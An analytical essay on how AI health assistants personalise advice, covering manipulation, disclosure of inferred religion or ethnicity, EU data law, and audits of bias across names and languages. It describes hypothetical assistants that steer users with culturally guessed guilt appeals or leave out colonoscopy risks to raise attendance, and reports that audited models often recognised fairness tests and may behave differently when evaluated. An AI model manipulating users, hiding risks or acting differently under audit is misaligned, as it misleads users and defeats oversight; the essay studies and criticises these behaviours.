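A screening programme may want higher attendance while a user wants to decide for themselves. *Trustworthiness, Non-Manipulation, and Public Health Guidance for Individuals* (Harvard and Winsberg, 2026) argues that guidance addressed to individuals should serve those individuals, as clinical medicine does, because being trustworthy means acting in the interests of the people who trust you. Its main example is the advice to stay indoors during wildfire smoke. For someone whose mental health suffers badly indoors, the benefit to their lungs may not outweigh the harm. Good guidance would include the size of the benefit and help them weigh it against that harm.

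The user in the screening example may face a similar conflict between their health and their fast. By Harvard and Winsberg's standard, even Reply 2 is incomplete, because it doesn't say how much a month's delay matters, how certain the evidence is or whether experts disagree. It would still be a reasonable first answer to a short question, as long as the assistant doesn't hide these things when the user wants to know more.

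Harvard and Winsberg also distinguish between two kinds of deference, following Carolyn McLeod and Emma Ryman. Partial deference, in which we let someone choose for us with our own goals in mind, can support our autonomy. In complete deference, we let someone do what they think best even though they don't know what we want. An assistant that steers a user by values it guessed from their culture treats the user as if they had deferred completely.

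Their ban on manipulation covers openly endorsing one option as well as hidden steering, because the writers of guidance know far more than their readers and the communication goes only one way. This seems too strict for an assistant. If a user mentions blood in their stool, the assistant should tell them plainly to see a doctor, and few people would call that manipulative.

An assistant is more like a clinician than a leaflet because the user can question its advice and it can ask what matters to them. This gives it more freedom to recommend something openly, but it has less excuse for guessing what matters to the user than a leaflet's writers, who have to make assumptions about readers they will never meet. The assistant may still have much more information than the user, and a conversation gives it more chances to steer them.

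### Vaccines and other risks to third parties

A person who skips a bowel test mainly risks their own health, but someone who refuses a measles vaccine may infect a baby too young to be vaccinated. Oxman and colleagues consider persuasion easier to justify when a choice endangers others, and Brown thinks exceptions are most likely when the harm to third parties is large.

An assistant can therefore argue more firmly for a vaccine that protects others. It can recommend the vaccine openly and mention the danger to other people even if the user asked only about their own risk. In *Trustworthy Public Health Advocacy*, Piasecki defends this kind of explicit, transparent, evidence-based advocacy. The argument doesn't apply equally to all vaccines. Tetanus doesn't spread from person to person, so a tetanus vaccine protects only the person vaccinated.

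The danger to others is rarely a good reason to hide a side effect. The assistant can make its case without hiding it. Oxman and colleagues also warn that people may lose trust and refuse later vaccines if they discover that the authorities played down a risk. Doctors still owe patients the truth when a disease is infectious. There could be emergencies in which only a misleading message would prevent a disaster, and neither Brown nor Breakey rules out an exception for them. But a developer should not build an assistant's everyday behaviour around such cases.

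Harm to third parties does not justify choosing the argument by the user's presumed group either. If refusing a vaccine endangers a baby, it does so whatever the refuser's background. Oxman and colleagues say that a decision to persuade should not affect any part of the population unfairly. An assistant could cause such unfairness by putting more pressure on users from communities with low vaccination rates.

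### A working distinction

Emphasis helps a user when the assistant stresses a fact because of something the user asked or said, and the fact could inform a decision either way. The assistant is steering the user if it instead stresses or omits a fact because of how it expects people from the user's presumed group to react.

One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the assistant would still include the fact if it made the user less likely to take the test. Reply 2 says that the laxative would break a fast that forbids drinking during the day. This could easily discourage someone from having a colonoscopy, so a system built only to raise attendance might leave it out. An assistant meant to help the user plan properly has to include it. The assistant would probably drop the family appeal in Reply 3 if it stopped working, and would mention the complications missing from Reply 4 if doing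 so raised attendance.

Which facts the assistant should stress can change when the user says what matters to them. Suppose they write, "I look after my mother, and I'm worried about what happens to her if I'm ill." The assistant can then explain that finding cancer early might help them keep caring for her, and discuss who could look after her on the day of a colonoscopy. If it mentioned only the benefit of finding cancer early, it would be using their worry about her to push them towards the test.

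General knowledge about a group can help an assistant inform users. For example, a developer who knows that many users fast can add the bowel preparation to the default answer for everyone. The assistant is steering users when it uses that knowledge to decide which of them won't hear about a risk.

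## What an assistant should disclose

An assistant doesn't need to announce that it has used something the user has just said. Before it relies on a guess about someone's religion, ethnicity or values, it should ask. If a user wants to know how it adapted an answer, it should explain fully. Disclosure is a weak safeguard on its own, because in several experiments people who knew how a message might influence them responded to it much as people who didn't know.

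### What there is to disclose

Suppose the assistant in Reply 3 of the screening example appeals to family duty because of a first name in its memory, and its developer trained it to get more people to take the test. It could disclose four things:

- that it adapted the answer ("I've personalised this reply")
- the cue ("I guessed from your saved name that you have a South Asian background")
- what changed ("I added the sentence about your family relying on you")
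- for whose benefit ("My developer trained me to increase screening")

Saying only that a reply was adapted tells the user very little, because that is also true of Reply 2, which only fits the colonoscopy preparation around the fast they mentioned. If the user knows which cue the assistant relied on, they can correct a wrong guess, and if they know what it changed, they can discount the family appeal. They also need to know the purpose, because the same sentence could be meant to help them decide or to raise attendance figures.

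The assistant may be unable to disclose all this accurately. It may lack information about what its developer rewarded, so the developer has to state the purpose. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that chatbots should disclose when a user's identity has influenced a recommendation, but the models they tested usually denied it. A record of which stored facts the software gave the model would be more reliable than the model's own explanation. But it would not show a guess based on the user's dialect, and it couldn't prove that a saved name affected the answer. To test that, the developer would have to generate the answer many times with and without the name and compare the results.

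### Four ways to tell the user

The assistant or its developer can disclose the guess behind Reply 3 before the appeal, alongside it, afterwards or somewhere else in the app.

| Form | What the user would see |
|---|---|
| Asking first | Reply 2, followed by "Would you like to talk through how this affects anyone else, such as your family?" |
| A line in the answer | "Your family relies on you, and looking after your health is part of looking after them. I added this because I guessed from your name that you have a South Asian background." |
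| An explanation on request | Reply 3 unchanged. If the user asks why it mentions their family: "You hadn't told me about your family. I guessed your background from your saved name and expected this point to persuade you." |
| A settings page | Reply 3 unchanged. Elsewhere in the app: "Background: probably South Asian (guessed from your name). Used for health and food answers. Correct, delete or stop guessing." |

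Asking first is the only approach that gives users a say before a culturally tailored appeal can affect them. It also makes guessing their culture unnecessary, because the assistant can ask anyone the same question.

Disclosing the inference in the answer is honest but awkward. Most people would find it odd to hear that their family relies on them, and then that the speaker had inferred this from their name. The awkwardness comes from tailoring the message to an inferred culture, so leaving out the disclosure would hide the problem without fixing it.

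Explaining the tailoring only on request keeps the answer short, but users have to suspect it before they ask. A correction made on a settings page can apply to every later conversation, but a person worried about cancer is unlikely to go looking for that page.

### Would the influence survive an explanation?

The main argument for disclosure relies on a publicity test of whether an influence could still be defended after being explained to the person it is aimed at. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, apply to governments a version they borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls. They say a government shouldn't adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens.

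"Survive" could mean that the influence would still work or that the user would still accept it. Whether it would still work is a poor test of whether it is wrong. A joke falls flat when someone explains it, even though telling it wrongs nobody. An open guilt trip can be wrong and still work on a person who knows exactly what is happening. A more useful test is whether the user would have good reason to object once they understood the influence.

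Reply 2 passes easily because the assistant can say, "I mentioned the laxative because you told me you were fasting," and probably no one would mind. Reply 3 is harder to defend because some users, though not all, would resent the assistant for using their name to find an argument that might persuade them. Reply 4 fails because the assistant couldn't explain why it left out the risk of colonoscopy without mentioning that risk.

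Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes a similar test. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, that is a sign that something has gone wrong. The constitution also allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. The assistant in Reply 3 doesn't know whether the user has a family, so it can't know whether its appeal is accurate or relevant.

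A weakness of the test is that somebody has to predict how users would react. The medical staff whom Derricks and Earl surveyed expected targeted brochures to build trust, but Black participants in several of their experiments were less trusting or less attentive. A developer who only imagines explaining an appeal may be just as overconfident. Explaining the appeal to users who ask would show the developer how they react.

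### Susser's proposals for health messages

Daniel Susser helped develop the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. Susser (2020), in *Ethical Considerations for Digitally Targeted Public Health Interventions*, discusses health agencies that might use targeted online messages to counter misinformation. Susser wants them first to take seriously the cost of bypassing people's ability to think and choose for themselves. If they go ahead anyway, they should design messages that people can easily understand and put in context, for example by making clear:

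- who is behind the message
- why this person is seeing it
- where to find more information
- how to opt out of future messages

An assistant could apply all four to Reply 3. Most users already know which company runs their assistant, so the first matters mainly when another organisation has shaped the advice, such as a clinic that sells colonoscopies. The second is the guess about the user's background. For the third, the assistant could link to the official screening leaflet, so the user can compare the reply with text written for everyone. The fourth is a setting that stops the assistant from using guesses about identity.

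Susser's list doesn't include what was changed in the message. That makes sense for an advertisement, because the whole message is aimed at the person. But Reply 3 mixes one targeted sentence with general medical facts, and the user can't tell which sentence was targeted.

Susser also argues that information isn't acceptable to use just because it exists. People share facts about themselves in a particular setting and expect certain recipients to use them for certain purposes. Health agencies should therefore be cautious about using such facts for targeting without clear, explicit consent. A user who tells an assistant their name probably expects to be called by it and is unlikely to expect the name to influence what the assistant says about cancer.

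Agencies should also keep their messages and log who saw them, so that auditors can review both. This is straightforward for a campaign with a dozen advertisements, but an assistant would have to store millions of private health conversations, which creates a new privacy risk. Auditors could avoid much of that risk by testing the assistant with invented users.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

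OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The new version has a section on how models should use memories and earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article for IT professionals, describes several of its rules:

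- The model shouldn't use or mention context "merely because it is available".
- It should distinguish what the user said from what it has concluded.
- It shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so.
- When something is unclear or sensitive, it should state its assumption or ask, and not decide silently.
- It should answer questions about how it used context completely and correctly.

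In Reply 3, the assistant breaks at least the rule on sensitive matters by acting on a guess about the user's background without telling them. The rule on one-off requests also applies to the user who once asked for a halal recipe.

Another part of the Spec seems to conflict with this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises it as telling the model to use what it knows silently or naturally where possible. The two instructions are compatible if an assistant uses ordinary facts silently but asks about sensitive guesses. For example, an assistant that knows a user is vegetarian can suggest lentil soup without explaining why.

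But the model still has to recognise which guesses are sensitive. In one of the Spec's examples, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and KIberblick reports that the model must not reveal this in a draft message to her colleagues. Few people would disagree, which illustrates Mowshowitz's complaint that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. A guess about religion that might improve someone's medical advice is a harder case.

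In a passage of the Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise considerations the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. On this view, the assistant may ask whether the user wants to consider their family, but it may not assume that they do.

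Anthropic relies less on rules of this kind and generally prefers good judgement. In its constitution, it asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and to care about their wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". It also warns Claude against assuming a user's age from inconclusive evidence, and the same caution would make sense for religion or ethnicity.

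The constitution also explains when rules are better. They are more predictable, they make violations easier to spot, and they make sense where individual judgement may not be robust enough. Guessing a user's culture looks like one of those cases, because models often guess badly from real conversations and users can't see when it happens. A rule requiring the assistant to ask first would be easy for outsiders to test.

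OpenAI says that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and the gap could be large for memory. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reports a study of 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT had initiated most of them, and they often contained psychological or personal information. Users may therefore not know about much of the information an assistant could draw on.

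### How people respond when they are told

The closest evidence on disclosing a guess comes from advertising. In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (2019), Tami Kim, Kate Barasz and Leslie John found that people minded more when a company used information it had inferred about them than when it used information they had stated themselves. People also minded more when the information came from outside the website where the ad appeared.

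The researchers then showed people advertisements with different explanations. Explanations that revealed an unacceptable use of information made the advertisements less effective, because people's concern about privacy grew relative to their wish for personalised advertising. Explanations that revealed an acceptable use made advertisements more effective on websites that people trusted. These findings support treating stated and inferred facts differently. They also mean that a company that infers users' culture has a commercial reason not to disclose it.

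Other kinds of disclosure change people's behaviour much less. For *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, which records the treatments someone would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. One option was already selected. The researchers told some people about this before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The preselected option still influenced both groups.

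Labels that identify a message as AI-written have had similar results. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. Some read that an AI had written the argument, some read that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The arguments moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly change how far their views moved.

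These results are consistent with each other if people react more to how someone has treated them than to being influenced. Telling readers that a company inferred something about them, or that someone chose a brochure because of their race, reveals something about them, while a label naming the author does not. None of these studies tested an assistant that admitted guessing a user's religion or ethnicity during a conversation about health, so the size of the reaction in that setting is unknown.

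The results also suggest that disclosure is not enough when an appeal is misleading or plays on unjustified guilt. A label may leave most of the appeal's effect in place, so the developer has to remove the appeal itself.

### Showing users the model's guesses

A settings page could show what the model has inferred as well as what the software has saved. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found patterns in the activations of several open chatbots that correspond to guesses about a user's age, gender, education and social class. They call this a "user model". Changing these patterns changed the style and content of the answers, which suggests that the guesses affect what users read.

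The same research group had already built an interface based on this finding, described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). A panel beside the conversation showed the chatbot's guesses about the user and updated them after each message. Users could also set a characteristic themselves and see how the answers changed.

The researchers tried the dashboard with 19 people. Participants liked seeing the guesses, felt more in control and used the panel to uncover biased answers. A user who suspects that the assistant mentioned family because of their background could change the guess and see whether the sentence disappears, which a written explanation can't easily let them do. But a trial of a new tool with 19 people can't show whether ordinary users would open such a panel every week or whether it would improve their decisions.

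Correcting the assistant's guess may also work better than asking it to stop guessing, as it did when Neplenbroek and colleagues steered small models. A developer who offers a "stop guessing" switch could therefore be promising something they can't deliver. An assurance that doesn't work is worse than none, so the developer would need to test the assistant's answers before offering the switch.

The dashboard covered four broad characteristics, none of them religion. Adding religion would display a guess that could cause the user serious trouble if an employer or relative saw the screen. It could also turn a vague pattern inside the model into a definite statement, such as "Muslim: 70%", which the user might take as the company's view of them.

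### Objections to disclosure

One objection to disclosure is that it can offend or frighten people. "I guessed that you're Muslim" may alarm a user from a country where the police monitor mosques, even if the assistant says this only to help with fasting. Derricks and Earl's results suggest that a clumsy notice could also make some users pay less attention to good medical advice.

This is a good reason not to attach such a line to every answer, but it doesn't justify guessing in secret. The assistant can usually ask about the fast without naming a religion, and then it has no guess to disclose. A user who asks why an answer mentioned their family already suspects something, and an evasive reply is likely to make them more suspicious.

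Asking also places a burden on users. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that explicit feedback takes effort, and that minority groups may have to give more of it because the defaults suit them less well. For example, a Bangladeshi user might have to explain themselves to get a suitable answer, while a White British user gets one at once. Better defaults reduce this problem, as does giving the useful facts before asking the question.

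Still, Kirk and colleagues think stating a preference engages the user in conscious reflection, while inference leaves the user passive. They also think profiling and invasions of privacy are more likely when a model learns people's characteristics implicitly. Stating preferences takes more effort, but it gives users some control over how the assistant represents them.

Another objection is that people ignore notices. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. If an assistant ended every answer with "I've personalised this reply", users would soon stop noticing it.

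An assistant should rarely add a notice that it has tailored a message. Users don't need one when the assistant is using something they just said. A question about a detail that affects the answer is harder to ignore than a standard warning, and an explanation given on request reaches only the people who want it.

The most serious objection is that disclosure may make people feel free to behave badly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see the jar better. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to reveal this conflict of interest, they gave more inflated advice than when they could hide it, and the people they advised didn't correct for it enough, so disclosure left those people worse off.

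Disclosure may not make an AI model feel free to mislead, as it might a person, but it could make the model's developer feel that way. A company might justify keeping Reply 3 by pointing out that its terms of service mention personalisation. Rules on disclosure therefore have to be combined with limits on the influence itself. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included such a limit, stating that personalisation should never override any principle in the document ranked above a "guideline", its weakest kind of default.

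### Inferred identity in EU data protection law

European law restricts some guesses about identity. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing personal data that reveal someone's racial or ethnic origin or religious beliefs, as well as data about their health, unless an exception applies. For a general assistant, the most relevant exception is explicit consent.

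In August 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 of the GDPR can cover data that reveal sensitive information only indirectly. Lithuanian law required people who ran publicly funded organisations to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing this name fell under Article 9 because it could indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Facebook's owner, Meta, the Court added that Article 9's prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

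On this reasoning, a company can't escape Article 9 by arguing that its assistant only guessed, or guessed wrongly. A memory entry such as "probably Muslim" is almost certainly covered. A first name stored to greet the user is much less likely to be covered, because otherwise nearly every address book would contain sensitive data. Article 9 is more likely to apply if the system infers ethnicity from the name and changes its medical advice as a result. It is less clear how the law applies to a pattern in a model's activations that nobody records or reads.

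Consent has to come before the processing, so disclosing the inference in the answer is too late, and a notice on a settings page isn't consent either. A question in the conversation comes closer if the assistant asks it before making the inference. Articles 15 and 16 of the GDPR give people a right to see the personal data a company holds about them and to have errors corrected, which supports both explaining the inference on request and letting users edit it on a settings page.

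The law can also be stricter than the ethical argument. A user who writes "I'm fasting for Ramadan" reveals a religious belief, so the company may need explicit consent to process even that. The company can ask for consent when someone opens an account or turns on memory, so the assistant doesn't have to interrupt the conversation.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in AI systems despite a company's efforts to keep them out. A company that found such data would have to remove them or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent the system from using them in its outputs. The exception would not cover Reply 3, because the assistant uses the guess to write the answer. Britain has its own version of the GDPR with a similar Article 9, but EU Court rulings since 2021 don't bind British courts.

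### A graded rule

The amount of disclosure should depend on where the information came from and how sensitive it is.

| What the assistant would rely on | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Something the user said in this conversation | Use it without a notice |
| A fact the user asked it to remember | Use it, and mention the source if the user may have forgotten |
| A note it saved without being asked | Check it before using it in advice that matters |
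| A guess about religion, ethnicity or cultural values | Ask about the fact or preference it needs, and otherwise leave the guess out |
| Any of these, when the user asks | Explain the cue, what changed and the purpose, and admit what it doesn't know |

An assistant doesn't need to point out that it is using something the user has just said, because the user already knows the source and can see the connection. For example, a user who has just mentioned fasting will understand why the assistant says, "You'd need to drink the laxative during the day, which may break your fast." Remembered facts need a little more care, since a user who mentioned prayer times a year ago may be startled to find them in an answer about hospital appointments.

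The rule for guesses is stricter because the user can't see them, they are often wrong, and people object more to an assistant using inferences about them than to it using what they have said. Asking also prevents the influence, while a notice may not change it. In the worked example with invented numbers, guessing beat asking only when the guess was almost certain to fit, and an assistant will rarely be that sure of a person's values.

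A question is worth the interruption when the assistant's guess concerns a sensitive characteristic, or when a mistake could affect a medical decision without the user noticing. The assistant does not need to ask about trivial guesses that the user will correct if they are wrong, such as assuming that someone who writes "colour" means soccer by "football". For the same reason, it can answer in the language the user writes in without asking.

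At a minimum, an assistant should explain fully how and why it tailored a message whenever the user asks. "I mentioned your family because I thought it was relevant" would be misleading if the developer had rewarded the system for raising attendance. When the assistant can't tell whether a saved name affected its answer, it should say so and offer to answer again without the name.

No form of disclosure makes Reply 4 acceptable. Even if a settings page included the notice "some answers leave out risks", the user still would not know the risks of colonoscopy.

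## What should stay the same for every user

An assistant can adapt its language, examples, order and practical advice to a user. But a guess about the user's culture should not change the facts, the risk figures, the options, the threshold for urgent care or the strength of a recommendation. Anyone can check whether it does by sending an assistant the same question many times with different cues about the user's culture. Recent tests have found few reliable differences in medical advice between racial groups, but a small test found large differences between languages.

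### The consistency norm

Users who ask the same question and have told the assistant the same relevant facts should get the same medical content, even if the assistant infers that they come from different cultures.

| Part of the answer | May it vary with inferred culture? | In the screening example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | No | The home kit involves no food or drink |
| Risk figures and how they are expressed | No | The chance of a torn bowel |
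| Options | No | Doing the kit now, or asking to move a colonoscopy |
| Threshold for urgent care | No | Which symptoms call for a doctor now |
| Strength of the recommendation | No | "You should" or "you could" |
| Language | Yes | English or Bengali |
| Examples | Yes | White rice or white bread as a low-fibre food |
| Order | Yes, if nothing important gets buried | The preparation first, or the risks first |
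| Practical fit | Yes | Ways to fit an appointment around the user's day |

A "yes" in the table means only that this norm allows the change. The assistant should still ask before it acts on a sensitive guess, such as one about the user's religion. Facts the user states can also change the medical content. For example, someone who takes blood thinners needs different advice about a colonoscopy.

Reply 1 in the screening example meets the norm because everyone who asks gets the same text. Reply 2 also meets it, since the assistant would give the same advice about the laxative to anyone who mentioned a fast. Reply 4 breaks it because the assistant leaves out the risks of colonoscopy when it presumes a user has a particular background.

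Reply 3 is harder to judge because it contains the same medical facts as Reply 2. Its sentence about family gives the user a further reason to take the test, so some users get a stronger push than others, which breaks the norm on the strength of recommendations. A developer might call the sentence an example, which the norm allows to vary, but an example illustrates a point already in the answer.

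Consistency alone does not make an answer acceptable. An assistant that hid the risks of colonoscopy from everybody would be consistent, but it would mislead all its users.

### One result, two figures

Suppose that screening for a certain cancer cuts deaths from 10 to 7 per 1,000 people. An assistant could express this invented result in two ways:

- absolute reduction: 10 − 7 = 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 people
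- relative reduction: 3 ÷ 10 = 30% fewer deaths

Suppose the assistant tells users it takes to be South Asian that screening means "30% fewer deaths", and tells everyone else that it means "3 fewer deaths per 1,000". Both statements are true, but the first sounds much more impressive. The 30% figure would also be true if screening cut deaths from 10 to 7 in a million.

As in Brown's example of the heart drug, a benefit given as a relative figure is hard to weigh against a harm given as an absolute risk. If the follow-up test seriously injures 1 in 1,000 people screened, only the users who heard "3 fewer deaths per 1,000" can see that screening prevents three deaths for each serious injury. A reviewer who checked each answer separately would find no false statement in either.

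Giving everyone both the absolute and relative reductions removes the difference: "Of 1,000 people who aren't screened, 10 die of this cancer. Of 1,000 who are screened, 7 do. That's 3 fewer deaths per 1,000, or a 30% reduction." The assistant can still explain them in different ways, such as by showing a picture of 1,000 dots to anyone who finds the numbers confusing.

### How to test for a gap

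A researcher can test the norm by asking an assistant the same question many times and changing only one cue, such as the first name in its memory. For each recommendation, the gap between two cues is:

gap = a/n − b/n

Here *n* is the number of answers collected for each cue, and *a* and *b* are the numbers of those answers that contain the recommendation. If the assistant meets the norm, the true gap is zero.

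The researcher has to repeat the question because a model's answers vary even when nothing in the prompt changes. Suppose the assistant advises seeing a doctor in 14 of 20 answers to "Emily" and 11 of 20 answers to "Fatima". The gap is 70% − 55%, or 15 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/20 + 0.55 × 0.45/20) ≈ 0.30

The true gap could be anything from about −15 to +45 points, so the test shows very little. With 1,000 answers for each name and the same percentages, the margin would shrink to about 4 points, and chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap.

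The same subtraction works for options that an assistant leaves out. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare how often a model omits a useful option for users with a certain attribute and for users without it. If an assistant left out the option to move the colonoscopy when advising 30% of users it took to be South Asian and 10% of other users, the difference would be 20 percentage points. Across 13 models, they found that adding a user's profile or memories to the prompt tended to narrow the range of options in open-ended advice.

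Many audits instead report a flip rate, which is how often an answer changes when the cue changes. This can mislead because answers can also change when the cue stays the same. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a clinical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases without changing anything. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs, a baseline they call the instability floor. The rate ranged from 2.2% for decisions about intensive care to 17.9% for whether to urge caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

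If a model makes a recommendation with probability *p*, two identical runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If a different cue changes the probability to *q*, the expected flip rate is:

average of the two floors + (q − p)²

Suppose an assistant sends 50% of one group and 60% of another to the emergency department with the same symptoms. Two answers for the same group would differ by chance 50% of the time in the first group and 48% in the second, which gives an average floor of 49%. The ten-point gap between the groups adds only 0.1², or one percentage point, so the flip rate, which is how often answers differ between groups, is 50%. An auditor who compared 50% with 49% might conclude that the assistant treated both groups alike. Comparing how often each group gets the recommendation would reveal the gap, given enough answers.

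### Audits of older models

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether the way people write affects the advice language models give them. They placed 8,011 real chatbot conversations before questions on subjects such as law, salaries and medicine. The 102 medical questions asked whether to seek care for a symptom, and a doctor had checked that the right answer didn't depend on the user's background. The researchers knew the backgrounds of the people in the conversations, but the models had only what those people had written.

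Llama 3 70B gave significantly different answers to Black and White users on just under half of the medical questions. Llama 3 and the other model, Qwen3 32B, both tended to recommend medical care more often to non-White users than to White users with the same symptoms. Users of mixed ethnicity, however, got this advice less often, as did older users. Qwen3 was also less likely to recommend care to non-binary users than to men. Advising too little care is usually more dangerous than advising too much, but unnecessary visits also have drawbacks, and the norm rules out differences in either direction.

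The figure of nearly half probably overstates the problem. The researchers measured the probability that a model would answer "yes", and a small change in probability can be statistically significant without changing the answer most users see. For each symptom, they also chose the version of the question that made the model least certain, so its answers were easy to change. The earlier conversations also differed in topic as well as author. In later work by Neplenbroek and colleagues, topic affected a model's salary advice much more than the user's group did.

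Tonneau and colleagues reused questions from this audit with several types of cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject they examined, the racial gap changed direction depending on the cue. An auditor who tested only names could therefore report the opposite bias from one who tested only dialect. A single cue gave a different direction from the majority of cues about a third of the time, so a good audit needs several cues.

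A model's advice can also change with how the patient writes. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited patients' messages in nine ways that didn't affect the medical facts, such as adding typos or extra spaces, making the language more colourful, or removing the patient's gender. They sent the messages to four models, including GPT-4. The advice on whether to manage the problem at home changed about 7 percentage points more often when a message was edited than when the same message was sent again. Colourful language had the largest effect, at about 13 points.

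Some of these changes were dangerous. After the edits, the rate at which models told patients to manage at home when clinicians thought they needed more care rose by about 4 points. Overall accuracy on these messages didn't change, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. When the messages had extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

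People writing in a second language may make more typos, so an assistant could give them worse advice even if it never guesses their culture. However, the researchers used a language model to make some of the edits and classify the answers, which may have introduced errors.

### Audits of newer models

More recent audits have found smaller differences. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models assessed job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files were identical except for names that suggested different races and genders. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The audit could still have missed small gaps, especially when models ranked emergency patients by priority.

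When the researchers showed the models four identical files with different names, the models ranked all four equally every time. Asked later what the request had been for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the files differed in quality, which disguised the purpose, the figure fell to 2%. An assistant may therefore behave differently in an obvious audit than with users, so auditors should make their questions look like ordinary ones.

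Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked 17 models to rate patients' pain and decide whether to give them opioids. The case descriptions either stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were reliably smaller than a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence on opioids was weaker, and in the first of their two studies they couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The commercial models were small, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

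The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. Depending on the model and its settings, the same White male patients got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers. Two people with the same background could therefore get very different advice from different assistants, and a norm for a single assistant can't prevent that.

In August 2026 a blogger ran a small, informal test of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. All 40 answers about chest symptoms told the user to take the symptoms seriously and get checked, whatever the user's name. In another test, one user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, while another mentioned double shifts and a hard-to-heat apartment. Gemini guessed that the first earned roughly ten times as much as the second, but recommended almost the same salary to both ($147,500 and $145,000). Book and travel recommendations varied more. A user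 who wrote with emojis got more romance novels, and one who wrote bluntly got more science fiction and thrillers.

This pattern is plausible, because developers have stronger reasons to prevent unequal medical advice than unequal book recommendations. But the blogger used only a handful of prompts and reported no statistical tests. Even if none of 40 answers dismisses a symptom, the true rate could be as high as 7%. Chest symptoms are also such an obvious reason to seek help that prompts about them would reveal only a severe bias.

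Newer models may treat groups more equally because of better training, but the tests have also changed. Names and short labels reveal less about a user than a whole conversation does. Tonneau and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 earlier conversations and found little average difference between Black and White users. The two larger audits from 2026 measured only scores, rankings and fixed choices, so an assistant could pass both and still write Reply 3.

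### Consistency across languages

The language of a question can change a model's threshold for recommending urgent care. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same patient to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The patient had a two-week headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. Wong asked 30 times in each language, first without a location and then with a sentence placing the patient in the United States. The table shows how often the model recommended the emergency room.

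| Language | No location | Patient in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the symptoms as almost equally severe in every language. Wong concludes that it guessed the patient's country from the language and followed that country's medical habits. The English results support this, because the emergency room rate fell from 30% to 7% when Wong placed the patient in Tokyo and to zero in Mumbai. If Wong is right, a Hindi speaker in San Francisco could get advice meant for someone in India.

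A guess about location can't fully explain the differences, because the rate still ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese when every patient was said to be in the United States. Stating the location did change which languages got the most urgent advice. The test covered only one model and one set of symptoms. Nobody independently checked that the six versions meant exactly the same thing, and no doctors judged which advice was right.

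Other researchers have found that the quality of medical answers varies by language. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) compares 56 models and reports performance gaps between languages. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) reports that language affected both diagnoses and the reasoning behind them, and that only OpenAI's o3 showed no overall effect, so more capable models may reduce the problem.

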